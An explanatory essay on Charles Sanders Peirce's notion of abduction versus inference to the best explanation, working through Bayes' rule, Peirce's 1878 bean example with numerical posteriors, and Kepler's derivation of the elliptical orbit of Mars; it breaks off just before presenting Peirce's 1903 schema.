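# Peirce's abduction, inference to the best explanation, and machine reasoning about hypotheses

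## Three kinds of inference and two meanings of abduction

Abduction is reasoning from a fact that needs explaining to a hypothesis that would explain it. Doctors do this when they infer a disease from symptoms, and so do drivers who suspect the battery when the car won't start. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term to distinguish this reasoning from deduction and induction, which logicians of his day already recognised. Philosophers have since given the word a second meaning, and computer scientists who build programs to find or judge explanations use the word in both senses.

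The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of walking into your kitchen one morning and finding a plate and a cup on the table, with breadcrumbs, butter, a jar of jam, a pack of sugar and an empty milk carton. You conclude that one of your housemates got up in the night for a snack and was too tired to clear up. This conclusion may be false even though everything you saw is really there. A burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have laid the things out to make you think someone had eaten. Most people would dismiss both stories because they seem contrived next to the first one, but no rule of logic excludes them.

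### Deduction, induction and abduction

In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all As are Bs, and this thing is an A, then it is a B, whatever A and B are. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule or proportion. For example, a researcher who questions 500 Flemish college students and finds that 480 of them speak both Dutch and French might conclude that about 96 per cent of all Flemish college students do. That conclusion could be wrong if the sample happens to be unrepresentative.

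Sources differ on exactly what counts as induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes the step in the other direction, from the 96 per cent to the conclusion that Louise, a Flemish student, speaks both languages. Peirce classed arguments from a known proportion in a population to a sample as "statistical deduction", according to the encyclopedia's *Charles Sanders Peirce*. In his later work he also used "induction" in a wider sense, to mean testing a hypothesis by its predictions.

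Abduction differs from deduction and induction in its appeal to explanation, though it can also draw on statistics. Suppose someone has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour. If they conclude that all elephants are grey only because all the observed ones were, the inference is induction. If they conclude this because it would best explain the long run of grey sightings, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the inference as abduction. The distinction is subtle, since the premises and conclusion are identical in both cases, and some philosophers treat induction as a special kind of abduction.

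Induction and abduction share two properties that deduction lacks. Both are ampliative, meaning that the conclusion says more than the premises contain. In the kitchen example, the premises list the things on the table, and the conclusion adds a hungry housemate. Both are also defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion even though the old premises remain true. Suppose you know that Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and a friend tells you that she has just seen them jogging together. You infer that they have made up. Then you learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle. The earlier premises are still true, but you no longer have good reason to think Tim and Harry are friends again. In a valid deduction, by contrast, the conclusion still follows however many premises you add.

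### Peirce's sense and the modern sense

Peirce (1839–1914) founded the philosophical movement of pragmatism and wrote on logic for more than fifty years, but he earned his living mostly as a scientist. He worked for the United States Coast and Geodetic Survey for thirty-two years, where his tasks included measuring the earth's gravity with pendulums. He had several names for abduction, among them "hypothesis" and "retroduction", and his account of it changed over time. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he admitted that he had confused it with a kind of induction in one earlier paper.

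In Peirce's mature sense, abduction is finding hypotheses worth testing. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he described how it starts. People always meet a new phenomenon with expectations, and they learn nothing new if it fulfils them. If it surprises them, they feel the need for an idea that would connect the surprise to the rest of their experience. Abduction is the reasoning by which they form such a hypothesis.

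In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Peirce's scheme, two more steps must follow. By deduction, the inquirer works out what else must be observable if the hypothesis is true. By induction, in Peirce's wide sense, the inquirer tests those predictions by experiment. If they hold, the inquirer deduces further predictions and tests again. If they fail, the inquirer returns to abduction for a new hypothesis, which must cover both the original surprise and the results of the failed test. Peirce thought that little is established before testing begins. He wrote in *Lowell Lecture VII* that checking how well a hypothesis fits the known facts is proper and necessary, but it "proves nothing but the ingenuity" of the fit.

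In the common modern sense, to make an abduction is to accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. Philosophers also call this inference to the best explanation, a phrase that Gilbert Harman brought into circulation in 1965. The physicist J. J. Thomson reasoned this way when he concluded that cathode rays, the beams that a high voltage produces in a glass tube with most of the air pumped out, consist of negatively charged particles, now called electrons. He found that the rays carry negative charge, and that electric and magnetic forces bend them just as those forces would bend such particles. His results did not entail this, and he had no useful statistics on the matter, yet he could "see no escape from the conclusion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this was because he could think of no better explanation, and perhaps of no other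 plausible one.

In the kitchen example, abduction in Peirce's sense leaves you with a suspicion to ask your housemates about at breakfast, while abduction in the modern sense leaves you with a belief.

Scholars dispute whether Peirce's abduction and inference to the best explanation should share a name, or count as one kind of reasoning at all. McAuliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, argues that philosophers of science have falsely cited Peirce's idea as a forerunner of the modern one. Campos (2011), in *On the distinction between Peirce's abduction and Lipton's inference*, objects more on logical than historical grounds, arguing that equating the two conflates abduction with induction, which Peirce kept apart because they have different aims. Kapitan, writing in The Commens Encyclopedia, a reference work on Peirce, calls the equation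 "at best, misleading" and also denies that thinking up a hypothesis is an inference of any kind.

Scholars disagree about what Peirce meant by abduction, even when they agree on what he did not mean. Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* starts from three competing readings of Peirce's mature work that McKaughan distinguished in 2008. In the first, abduction generates hypotheses; in the second, it justifies believing that they are probably true; and in the third, it picks out which of them deserve to be pursued. Mohammadian rejects the second reading and combines the other two, and "finding hypotheses worth testing" is a fair summary of the combined reading.

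The critics have the stronger case on the history. According to *Peirce on Abduction*, a supplement to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that uses the word in the modern sense, Peirce's writings on abduction never refer to the notion of a best explanation. But the history does not settle how people should use the word today, and most philosophers now use it in the modern sense.

### Hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection

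Much of the confusion clears up once we distinguish two tasks. Hypothesis generation produces candidate explanations, and hypothesis selection ranks them or chooses among them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of abduction in language models on this distinction. (A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.) In the survey's everyday example, a browser shows an error and the user infers that the Wi-Fi may be down. A mistyped address or a fault at the website would also explain the error. Listing these possible explanations is generation, and settling on the Wi-Fi is selection.

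People often choose between explanations by their explanatory virtues, the features said to make an explanation good, such as simplicity, scope and fit with what they already know. For example, a burglar in the kitchen is not the simplest explanation.

This split matters for reading results about machines because researchers use "abductive reasoning" for two different tasks. Some give a model a list of explanations and ask for the best, which tests only selection. Others ask it to write an explanation from scratch. Salimi and colleagues cite one study in which abduction was the easiest of the three kinds of inference for language models, and another in which models that were good at deduction struggled with abduction. They attribute such conflicts to the lack of a shared definition. To fix this, they define "abduction" to include both generating and selecting explanations, following the modern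 literature on inference to the best explanation rather than Peirce.

Other papers use these terms differently. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) treats generating and selecting hypotheses as two types of abduction, and uses "inference to the best explanation" only for selection. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) uses "weak abduction" for generating a hypothesis without much commitment to it, and "strong abduction" for inferring the best or most probable one. It argues that current language models perform at least weak abduction, because they often produce a plausible explanation when given a riddle.

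A story that Mohammadian retells from radio astronomy illustrates both jobs. In 1964 and 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson kept picking up a faint noise with their antenna, equivalent to a temperature about four degrees above absolute zero, even when they pointed it at dark sky. The source might have been nearby New York City, the pigeons nesting in the antenna, or the remains of a recent atomic test near Hawaii. It was sensible to check New York first, since they only had to turn the antenna towards the city. Checking the pigeons meant removing them and cleaning the antenna, and checking the atomic test meant a long wait to see whether the signal faded. None of the three explained the noise. Penzias and Wilson heard about the right hypothesis in a casual conversation. Theorists had predicted that the Big Bang, the hot early state of the universe, would have left uniform radiation at about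 the temperature they were measuring.

Trying New York first was selection, but the two men didn't have to think it the most probable source. It was the easiest idea to check. In Peirce's doctrine of the economy of research, the choice of what to test first should depend on how plausible a hypothesis is, what resources the test would take, and what we could learn from it. A hypothesis can therefore be the best one to test first even if it is much less plausible than others. The story also shows that selection of either kind, for testing or for belief, is limited to the hypotheses already proposed. However carefully the two men had ranked their first three candidates, they would have chosen a wrong one, because the true explanation was not yet among them.

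### Bayes' rule

Where people can put probabilities on hypotheses, they have an exact way to revise them. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. (In ordinary English the "likelihood" of a hypothesis would be how probable the hypothesis is, so the technical term takes some getting used to.) P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. P(E) is the probability of getting the evidence one way or another, with the hypothesis true or false:

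P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

In words, multiply the prior by the likelihood, then divide by the total probability of the evidence.

Take the browser error again, with invented numbers. Suppose the Wi-Fi is down on 5 per cent of the occasions when you try to open a page, and that no page ever loads when it is down. Suppose also that 2 per cent of pages fail to load when the Wi-Fi is working. The prior for "the Wi-Fi is down" is 0.05 and the likelihood of an error on that hypothesis is 1. The posterior is

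(1 × 0.05) / (1 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.069 ≈ 0.72

In 1,000 attempts, the Wi-Fi is down 50 times, and you get an error each time. In the other 950 attempts the Wi-Fi works, and you get 19 errors. Of the 69 errors, 50 (72 per cent) come from the Wi-Fi.

If the Wi-Fi instead fails only once in 1,000 attempts, the likelihood is still 1, so a dead connection would explain the error as well as before. But only about one in 21 errors now comes from the Wi-Fi, so the posterior is about 5 per cent, which shows that a hypothesis can be improbable even when it would make the evidence certain.

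The rule also handles defeasibility. The first set of numbers gave a posterior of 72 per cent that the Wi-Fi was down. If a second website then loads, the posterior drops to 0, even though the first error did occur, because the likelihood of a website loading with the Wi-Fi down is 0.

The formula contains no term for explanation, and somebody has to think of a hypothesis and assign it a prior before applying it. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that explanatory considerations should guide the choice of priors, and of likelihoods where nothing else fixes them, which would give inference to the best explanation a place inside Bayesian reasoning. The proposal is attractive, but any errors in how people judge explanations would carry over into the probabilities they assign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly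 overrated the probability of simpler explanations in some situations.

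## Peirce's bag of beans, 1878

Peirce's *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* appeared in *Popular Science Monthly* in August 1878, the last of six articles he wrote for the magazine on the logic of science. The philosopher Morris Cohen later reprinted it in the collection *Chance, Love, and Logic*. The article uses a bag of beans to explain the three kinds of inference in its title. "Hypothesis" was Peirce's name for abduction at the time.

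### Rule, Case and Result

Peirce imagines entering a room that contains several bags of different kinds of beans. A handful of white beans lies on the table. After some searching, he finds that one bag contains only white beans, and he infers "as a probability, or as a fair guess" that the handful came from that bag.

He then divides the inference into three statements. The Rule is that all the beans from this bag are white, the Case is that these beans are from this bag, and the Result is that these beans are white. Each kind of inference uses two of the statements as premises and the third as its conclusion.

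| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and Case | Result |
| Induction | Case and Result | Rule |
| Hypothesis | Rule and Result | Case |

In the deduction, you know what is in the bag and saw someone take the handful from it, so you can say what colour the beans are without looking. In the induction, you take a handful from a bag whose contents you don't know, see that the beans are white, and conclude that the whole bag is white. Peirce compares this to "rowing up the current of deductive sequence". In the hypothesis, you know the colour of the handful and the contents of the bag, and infer where the handful came from.

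Only the deduction is valid. The hypothesis has a form that logicians call affirming the consequent, which is a standard fallacy: if P then Q; Q; therefore P. If the beans are from this bag, they are white; they are white; therefore they are from this bag. Both premises would still be true if someone had brought the beans home from a shop. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the justification of abduction*, show the same gap with an animal that has horns, a beard and cloven hooves and chews the cud. Goats have all these features, so you infer that the animal is a goat, but a Siberian ibex has them too. (Researchers have since tested language models on syllogisms of this form.)

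Peirce wrote that hypothesis is, as a general rule, "a weak kind of argument". Often we can't say that we believe its conclusion, only surmise that it may be true. But he thought such an inference differed only in degree from the one we make when we feel as if we remember what happened yesterday and conclude that we do, which few people would call a guess.

In 1878 Peirce's view was closer to the modern sense of abduction than his mature view would be. In the article's definition, someone finds a "very curious circumstance", sees that it would make sense as a case of some general rule, and "thereupon" adopts that supposition. The person in the bean room reaches a conclusion he holds to be probable, and the syllogism includes no step for testing it. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, describes abduction in this early period as an "evidencing process", a weak relation of support between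 premises and a conclusion.

### The beans with numbers

If we add some details about the room, we can use Bayes' rule to work out how good the guess about the bag is, which we can't do from the syllogism alone.

Suppose there are ten bags of beans, each so large that removing a handful barely changes the mix of colors. One bag contains only white beans, and the other nine are half white and half black. Someone picked a bag, with an equal chance of picking each, and drew a random handful of five beans from it, all white.

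The prior for the white bag is 1/10, and the likelihood of five white beans from that bag is 1. A half-white bag gives five white beans with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The posterior for the white bag is therefore

(1 × 1/10) / (1 × 1/10 + 1/32 × 9/10) = 32/41 ≈ 0.78

Of 320 such handfuls, 32 would come from the white bag, all of them white. The other 288 would come from the half-white bags, and about nine of those would be all white. So 32 of the 41 all-white handfuls would come from the white bag.

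Now suppose there is only one bean on the table, and it is white. A half-white bag would produce a white bean half the time, so the posterior for the white bag falls to 2/11, or about 0.18. The wording of the Rule and the Result is the same as before, apart from a plural, but the guess has gone from probably right to probably wrong. The white bag is still the best guess, since it is twice as probable as any of the nine half-white bags, which have a posterior of 1/11 each, but the odds against it are more than four to one. This should worry anyone who accepts hypotheses because they beat their rivals.

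The rival bags matter just as much. Suppose that one of the bags Peirce never opened is also all white, so that two bags are white and eight are half white. Five white beans now give the bag he found a posterior of

1 / (1 + 1 + 8 × 1/32) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

| White beans in the handful | Posterior of the known bag if no other bag is all white | Posterior if one unsearched bag is also all white |
|---|---|---|
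| 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

If Peirce found the only bag of white beans, a bigger handful can make you as sure as you like that the beans came from it. If there is a second, unopened one, the posterior for the bag he found never exceeds a half, because every white bean supports both bags equally. The strength of the inference therefore depends on what "after some searching" means. Peirce knows whether there is a second white bag if he opened every bag, but not if he stopped at the first white one, and the syllogism is the same in both cases.

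The syllogism also leaves out prior probabilities. If the white bag stood open next to the table and the other nine were tied shut, you might reasonably give it a prior of 1/2 instead of 1/10. The probability that the beans came from the white bag would then be 67 per cent after one white bean and about 97 per cent after five.

It also matters how the beans got into the handful. If a cook picked out white beans on purpose, any of the ten bags could have supplied them, so the likelihood is 1 for every bag and the posterior of the white bag stays at 1/10 however many beans there are. But Peirce says the bags hold "different kinds of beans". If he means that each bag holds one kind and only one bag is white, then no other bag could have produced even one white bean, and the inference is certain. That may be why the inference seems stronger in his version than with half-white bags.

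Even that certainty holds only if the handful came from one of the bags in the room. If it came from somewhere else, the ten bags are a bad lot, a set of candidates that doesn't include the true one, and the calculation divides the probability among wrong answers.

Peirce partly recognized this later in the article, where he says that explaining the facts is only part of our reason for adopting a hypothesis. The other part is that, if the hypothesis were false, we would probably have seen something different. This amounts to comparing likelihoods. In the example above, if the beans had come from a half-white bag instead, some of the beans on the table would probably have been black.

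He also gave a version of the inference that starts from a mismatch. Most of the beans in this bag are white, but few of the beans in this handful are, so the handful probably came from another bag. He warned that such reasoning is not safe in general, because a premise can make a result improbable without the result making the premise improbable. Suppose this bag is 80 per cent white and a handful of five contains just one white bean. This bag would give such a handful about once in 156 draws. But if all the other bags are 99 per cent white, they would give one about once in 20 million draws, so the handful almost certainly came from this bag.

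### Canopies, fossils and torn paper

Peirce's other examples have the same form as the bean example, but some are much stronger than others. He once landed at a seaport in a Turkish province and, while walking to the house he was to visit, met a man on horseback surrounded by four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. Peirce inferred that this was the governor of the province, because he could think of nobody else who would receive such an honour. That is a decent reason, but its strength depends on how much he knew about Turkish provinces, since a visiting prince might have travelled in the same way.

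In another example, people far inland find fossils that look like the remains of fish, and suppose that the sea once covered the land. In a third, countless documents and monuments refer to a conqueror called Napoleon Bonaparte. Readers in 1878 had probably never met him, but they could not explain the documents and monuments without supposing that he had existed.

The most carefully argued example is about a torn piece of paper with anonymous writing on it. Someone suspects a certain man and searches his desk, to which only that man has had access. The desk contains another piece of paper whose torn edge fits the first in every irregularity. Peirce calls it a fair inference that the man wrote the text. He argues that two torn pieces are extremely unlikely to fit by accident, so only a very small proportion of such inferences would mislead us.

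This is a much stronger argument than the one about the beans, because white beans are common and matching tears are not. Its strength depends on how the searchers chose the desk. Suppose two unrelated scraps fit this well once in a million times. If the searchers open one suspect's desk and find a match, they can all but ignore the chance of an accident. If they compare the paper with scraps from 100,000 desks, they have nearly a 10 per cent chance of finding an accidental match, which would cast suspicion on that desk's owner. The article's rule of thumb works because the searchers already had a suspect when they began.

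Peirce had defended hypothesis quite differently in lectures at Harvard in 1865. As Bellucci and Pietarinen reconstruct the argument, he held that deduction, induction and hypothesis are irreducible to one another, so any justification of hypothesis must itself be a hypothesis. If deduction alone could justify hypothesis, hypothesis would be a kind of deduction. Bellucci and Pietarinen accept that this argument is circular but deny that it is viciously so. Even if they are right, a defence of hypothesis in general gives us no way to distinguish strong hypotheses from weak ones. We can do that by considering how often such inferences go wrong, which also explains why a torn edge is stronger evidence than a white bean.

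### Induction classifies and hypothesis explains

Peirce also uses the torn paper to distinguish induction from hypothesis. If the larger irregularities of the two edges match, induction lets you conclude that the smaller ones will match too, but not who wrote the text. Inferring the paper's owner from its shape is hypothesis, which Peirce calls "a bolder and more perilous step".

Peirce says that in induction we infer that facts like those we have observed hold in cases we haven't examined. In hypothesis we infer a fact quite different from anything observed, which would have produced the observations according to known laws. He writes that "the former classifies, the latter explains." The inferred fact is often one we cannot observe directly, such as Napoleon's existence, and more sampling would not change that. Peirce therefore denied that hypotheses are stopgaps that scientists will one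 day replace with inductions.

Two examples from physics make the contrast clearer. Water expands when heated, and a physicist who measures its volume at several temperatures can fit a formula such as

v = 1 + at + bt² + ct³

where v is the relative volume, t is the temperature, and a, b and c are numbers that the physicist picks to match the measurements. If the formula also fits new measurements at other temperatures, the physicist concludes by induction that it holds throughout that range. It describes the expansion well enough, but it gives no idea why water expands.

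The kinetic theory of gases explains Boyle's law, under which doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume. According to the theory, a gas consists of small, solid molecules, far apart and moving very fast, which hold up a piston only by hitting it. When the piston moves in, more molecules are close to it and each travels a shorter distance before its course changes, so they hit it more often. The theory also explains why Boyle's law is not quite exact. If the molecules take up noticeable space, they hit the piston more often than the law requires, and if they attract one another, less often. Peirce thought a hypothesis's greatest triumph was to explain the deviations from a formula as well as the formula itself.

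Peirce used the history of this theory to show how a hypothesis gets stronger. When Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738, only Boyle's law supported it, and Peirce says people neglected it "quite naturally and deservedly". By 1878 physicists had connected it with the mechanical theory of heat. They had found that when a gas expands without doing work, only a very small amount of heat disappears, which meant that its particles attract one another slightly and do not repel one another at all. Peirce recognised only two sources of force, the motion of bodies and the attractions and repulsions between them. Since the particles did not repel one another, the pressure had to come from their motion.

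The theory explained Boyle's law equally well at both dates, but by the later one it fitted better with the rest of physics. In Bayesian terms, its prior had gone up. "Deservedly" seems fair if the question in 1738 was whether to believe Bernoulli. If the question was whether to investigate his idea, the neglect seems more like a mistake, though that is easy to say now. The 1878 article does not separate the two questions.

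### Three rules for a fair test

Peirce knew that people can find support for almost anything if they look for it. He complained about scholars of mythology who noticed that the careers of legendary heroes resembled the course of the sun, and concluded that the heroes were personifications of it. He says an "ingenious logician" had mocked them with a little book that found a surprising number of resemblances between Napoleon and the sun, and proved by the same method that Napoleon was only a personification of it. Peirce concluded that any two things resemble each other as strongly as any other two, if far-fetched resemblances count.

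He therefore gave three rules that people must follow if their hypotheses are to be probable.

1. They should put the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that will test it, and so find out whether its predictions come true.
2. They should choose at random the respects in which they look for resemblances, and not just the kind of prediction for which they already know the hypothesis is good.
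3. They should record the failures as honestly as the successes.

In the bean room, you might ask whether the beans on the table are also the same size as those in the white bag, and decide before you look that a difference will count against the hypothesis that they came from it. You should not choose size because you have already noticed that it matches. If the sizes match but the beans on the table are much drier, you should report that too.

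The three rules forbid people to count data as a test of a hypothesis they made up after seeing that data, or to report only the tests that came out right. Both faults are still common in research. But the rules apply only to testing hypotheses, which Peirce would later assign to induction. They don't cover how to find a hypothesis or when a fact needs one.

### Why Peirce gave up this account

Peirce came to believe he had mixed up two kinds of reasoning. He admitted this several times, but he did not always say the mistake was in the same writings.

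In a 1902 manuscript, which volunteers have transcribed on FromThePage, Peirce criticized an essay on probable inference that he had published in 1883. His "capital error", he wrote, was not seeing that the reasoning he described there could not be what leads us to adopt a hypothesis. He said he had been so preoccupied with the forms of the syllogism that his idea of abduction was bound to confuse two kinds of reasoning. The same criticism applies to the bean example. By the time anyone can write down the Rule, the Result and the Case, they have already opened the white bag and thought of it as the source. In the story, this happens during the "searching", before the syllogism starts.

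A year later, in *Lowell Lecture VIII*, he told his audience that he no longer introduced induction and abduction through the syllogism, because it gave little idea of their real nature to anyone who had not studied syllogisms very deeply. He still credited the syllogism with giving him the idea of abduction. He also defended the 1878 article by name, as one of several early papers that had correctly set out the "absolute disparateness" of the three kinds of inference. In that lecture he admitted to confusion only in his 1883 essay, which he wrote when he was so preoccupied with induction that he forgot what was peculiar to abduction.

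Peirce was harder on himself in a letter to the editor Paul Carus, written in about 1910, which Ben Udell (2015) quotes on an email list about Peirce. Peirce admitted that in almost everything he printed before 1900 he "more or less mixed up hypothesis and induction". That includes the article with the beans. He blamed logicians' narrow and formalistic idea of inference, which required it to start from fully stated judgments.

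In the letter, Peirce also wrote that he used to confuse two ways of following up a hypothesis, or at least had failed to separate them sharply. One is to go back to the puzzling fact and look for other features that the hypothesis would explain. Peirce counted this as more of the reasoning that had produced the hypothesis, and he now called that reasoning retroduction. The other, which he thought was usually better, is to work out a variety of observable consequences and check how nearly they agree with the facts. He classed this as a form of induction and called it "qualitative induction".

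The letter of 1910 looks like a fairer judgement of the 1878 article than the kinder verdict, though the kinder one has some support. The article does insist that explaining is not generalising, and the torn paper illustrates this well. But the confusion is there too. The article gives a second definition of hypothesis, in which we find that two things are strongly alike in some respects and infer that they are alike in others. A few pages later, Peirce says that no mistake in practical logic is more frequent than thinking that likeness in some respects makes likeness in others any more probable. His remedy is to choose the respects at random, which makes the inference a kind of sampling, with features in place of beans. He even says that it involves the same principle as induction "in a modified form". The three rules add to the confusion, because he offers them as rules for making hypotheses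 but they are about testing.

In a later passage that *Peirce and the neo Peirceans* quotes, Peirce calls abduction "merely preparatory" and says that treating abduction and induction together as a single argument is one of the worst and most common confusions in the logic of science.

Peirce returned to beans in *Lowell Lecture VII*, this time coffee beans. He draws a handful from a bag, finds that one bean in ten is what he calls a "female berry", and concludes that about a tenth of the whole bag will be the same, or that further handfuls will correct the figure. He calls this an induction, and it requires no guess about where the handful came from.

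## Kepler's orbit of Mars and Peirce's later account

Between 1601 and 1605 the German astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that Mars orbits the Sun in an ellipse, a slightly flattened circle. He published the result in 1609 in *Astronomia Nova* ("New Astronomy"), which includes many of his false starts. In *Kinds of Reasoning*, a passage from the 1890s, Peirce called this work "the greatest piece of Retroductive reasoning ever performed". Retroduction was his other name for abduction. He defined it as adopting a hypothesis provisionally, because further experiments should show that it is false if it is.

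### A circle that was wrong by eight arcminutes

Kepler worked from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whom he had joined in Bohemia. Tycho had recorded the direction of Mars to within about 2 arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide. The records gave no distances, and Tycho had made them from Earth, which was itself moving.

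For about eighteen centuries astronomers had used circles to model the orbits of planets, and Kepler began the same way. He put the Sun a little to one side of the centre of a circle. He put the equant, a point from which Mars would seem to move at a constant rate, on the other side. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy, whose model had the Earth where Kepler put the Sun, had placed the centre halfway between the two points. Kepler didn't assume this and looked for the position of the centre that fitted the observations best.

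To fit the model, Kepler used oppositions, when the Earth passes directly between the Sun and Mars and an observer on Earth sees Mars in the same direction as someone on the Sun would. He had twelve and fitted the model to four of them by trial and error. As Boccaletti (2001) recounts in *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse*, Kepler asked readers who found the method wearisome to pity him, since he had gone through it at least seventy times. He then checked the model against the other eight oppositions. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of course notes from Tufts University, gives the average error as about 50 arcseconds and the largest as 2 arcminutes 12 arcseconds. Tycho's observations could not have supported a better fit.

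The model was still false. When Kepler used observations away from opposition to calculate Mars's distance from the Sun, he found that the centre of the orbit had to lie about halfway from the Sun to the equant. His model put it 0.61 of the way. Moving the centre to the halfway point improved the distances but made the direction of Mars from the Sun wrong by up to 8 arcminutes.

Eight arcminutes is about a quarter of the apparent width of the Moon, and astronomers before Tycho had accepted errors of 10 arcminutes. Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements, so he concluded that he had to give up the circle, the equant, or both. He wrote that "these eight minutes alone will have led the way" to the reform of all astronomy.

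### The oval and the ellipse

Kepler gave up the equant first. He believed that the Sun pushed the planets round, and he saw no physical reason why a planet should move at a constant angular speed about an empty point in space. He supposed instead that a planet moves more slowly the farther it is from the Sun. This was hard to calculate with, so he used an approximation, now called the area law, in which the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. For the Earth's orbit, the approximation was accurate to 34 arcseconds.

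He then tried the area law on a circular orbit for Mars. The model worked at the two ends of the orbit, where Mars is nearest to the Sun and farthest from it, and at the two sides. At the points in between, called the octants, it was again wrong by about 8 arcminutes. Mars moved too fast in the model near the ends and too slowly near the sides. If the area law was right, the orbit had to enclose less area near the sides than a circle does, so it had to be some kind of oval.

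Kepler's first oval was egg-shaped because he had derived it from a physical hypothesis about how the planet might move itself in and out. He replaced it with an ellipse of almost the same shape only because the areas inside an egg are hard to calculate. The errors were about the same size as before, but in the opposite direction.

| Orbit, with the area law | How far the sides come in, per 100,000 of radius | Error at the first octant | Error at the third octant |
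|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | +8′ 21″ | −8′ 1″ |
| Ellipse standing in for the egg | 858 | −8′ | +7½′ |
| Final ellipse | 429 | about 0 | about 0 |

The obvious remedy was to bring in the sides half as far, by 429 parts instead of 858. But Kepler wanted a reason for this number, and he found one by accident when he noticed that the secant of an angle in his diagram was 1.00429.

If the circle's radius is 1, the distance *e* from its centre to the Sun is about 0.09265, by Kepler's estimate. From a point on the side of the circle, the distance to the Sun is √(1 + e²), or about 1 + e²/2, which is 1.00429. This is also the secant of the angle between the lines from that point to the centre and to the Sun. If Mars is instead at a distance of 1 from the Sun there, it lies inside the circle by almost exactly the amount Kepler needed.

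He extended this to the whole orbit with the rule

r = a(1 + e cos E)

where r is the distance from the Sun to Mars, a is the radius of the circle, and E is an angle at the centre of the circle, measured from the end where Mars is farthest from the Sun. The rule matched the distances he had already worked out from Tycho's observations. Even then he went wrong once more. He had the right distances but marked them off so that Mars lay on the radii of the circle, which produced an orbit with puffed-out cheeks and the wrong directions. When he put Mars on lines perpendicular to the long axis, he got an exact ellipse. "O ridiculous me!" he wrote, for not having seen it sooner.

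Kepler compared the final theory with 28 of Tycho's observations. The average error was under 3 arcminutes and the largest under 6, whereas the standard tables of the time had been wrong about Mars by almost 5 degrees in 1593. Yet the ellipse is only 0.43 per cent narrower than it is long, so on a page you could not tell it from a circle.

### Did Kepler only describe the path?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that Kepler had made hardly any inference. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he compared Kepler to a navigator who sails along a coast until he is back where he started and then reports that the land is an island. Kepler had likewise summed up the observed places of Mars in one curve. Mill counted only the step from observed places to unobserved ones as real induction, whether the unobserved places lay between the observed points or in future orbits.

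The philosopher and historian of science William Whewell disagreed. As Lugg (1989) explains in *History, Discovery and Induction*, Whewell accepted that the ellipse describes the path of Mars, but he held that describing it involved inference. He thought that any competent astronomer could have filled in the gaps once the curve was known, and that Kepler's achievement was to bring the idea of an ellipse to observations that did not contain it.

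Peirce answered Mill more rudely, writing that Mill had certainly never read Kepler's book and seemed to imagine that Tycho had supplied all the positions of Mars in space. Peirce argued that even if Tycho had, finding a general expression for them would have been an inference. But Kepler had only the apparent positions, as seen from the Earth.

This last point is the strongest objection to Mill's comparison. The navigator can see the coast, but nobody had seen the orbit of Mars. To place Mars at a single point in space, Kepler needed a theory of the Earth's orbit and the direction of Mars from the Sun. He kept using his first model for the directions, which it gave accurately even though he knew it was false.

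Mill was partly right. The ellipse doesn't explain why Mars moves as it does, and Kepler's own explanation, which involved magnetic fibres inside the planet, was mistaken. In 1878 Peirce himself classed fitting a formula to the expansion of water as induction, because the formula explained nothing. A year earlier, in "The Fixation of Belief", he had described Kepler as undertaking to draw a curve through the places of Mars, a description Mill could have written and one that Oddly Influenced quotes in *Peirce on Kepler*. Boccaletti also quotes a passage in which Peirce calls Kepler's work the greatest piece of *inductive* reasoning. The best defence of the later label is that the ellipse explains why Mars appears where it does from a moving Earth.

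Peirce also argued that it mattered how Kepler reached the ellipse. He wrote that Kepler never changed his theory "capriciously" and always had a rational motive for each change. The ellipse therefore stood on "a totally different logical footing" from a curve chosen at random and then found to fit. This seems right. Whewell counted nineteen hypotheses about Mars in Kepler's work. If Kepler had chosen nineteen curves at random and kept the one that fitted, the fit would have been weaker evidence, for the same reason that a match is weaker evidence after a search through thousands of desks. But the errors of the circle and of the first ellipse had already narrowed down where the orbit must lie.

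Isaac Newton was less impressed than Peirce, and remarked that Kepler knew the orbit was oval and "guest it to be elliptical". His criticism was fair, since other curves very close to the ellipse would have fitted Tycho's observations as well. Tufts University also cites a study of Kepler's manuscripts by Voelkel, who found that Kepler did not reach his conclusions by the route he laid out in the book, although it reads like a diary. Peirce was therefore praising an argument that Kepler had arranged for readers, which may be just as good an argument but is weaker evidence of how discoverers think.

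### The schema of 1903

In his 1903 Harvard lectures on pragmatism, Peirce gave abduction the three-line form that philosophers now quote most often. It appears in the section printed as *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. Here are the three lines next to the case of Mars.

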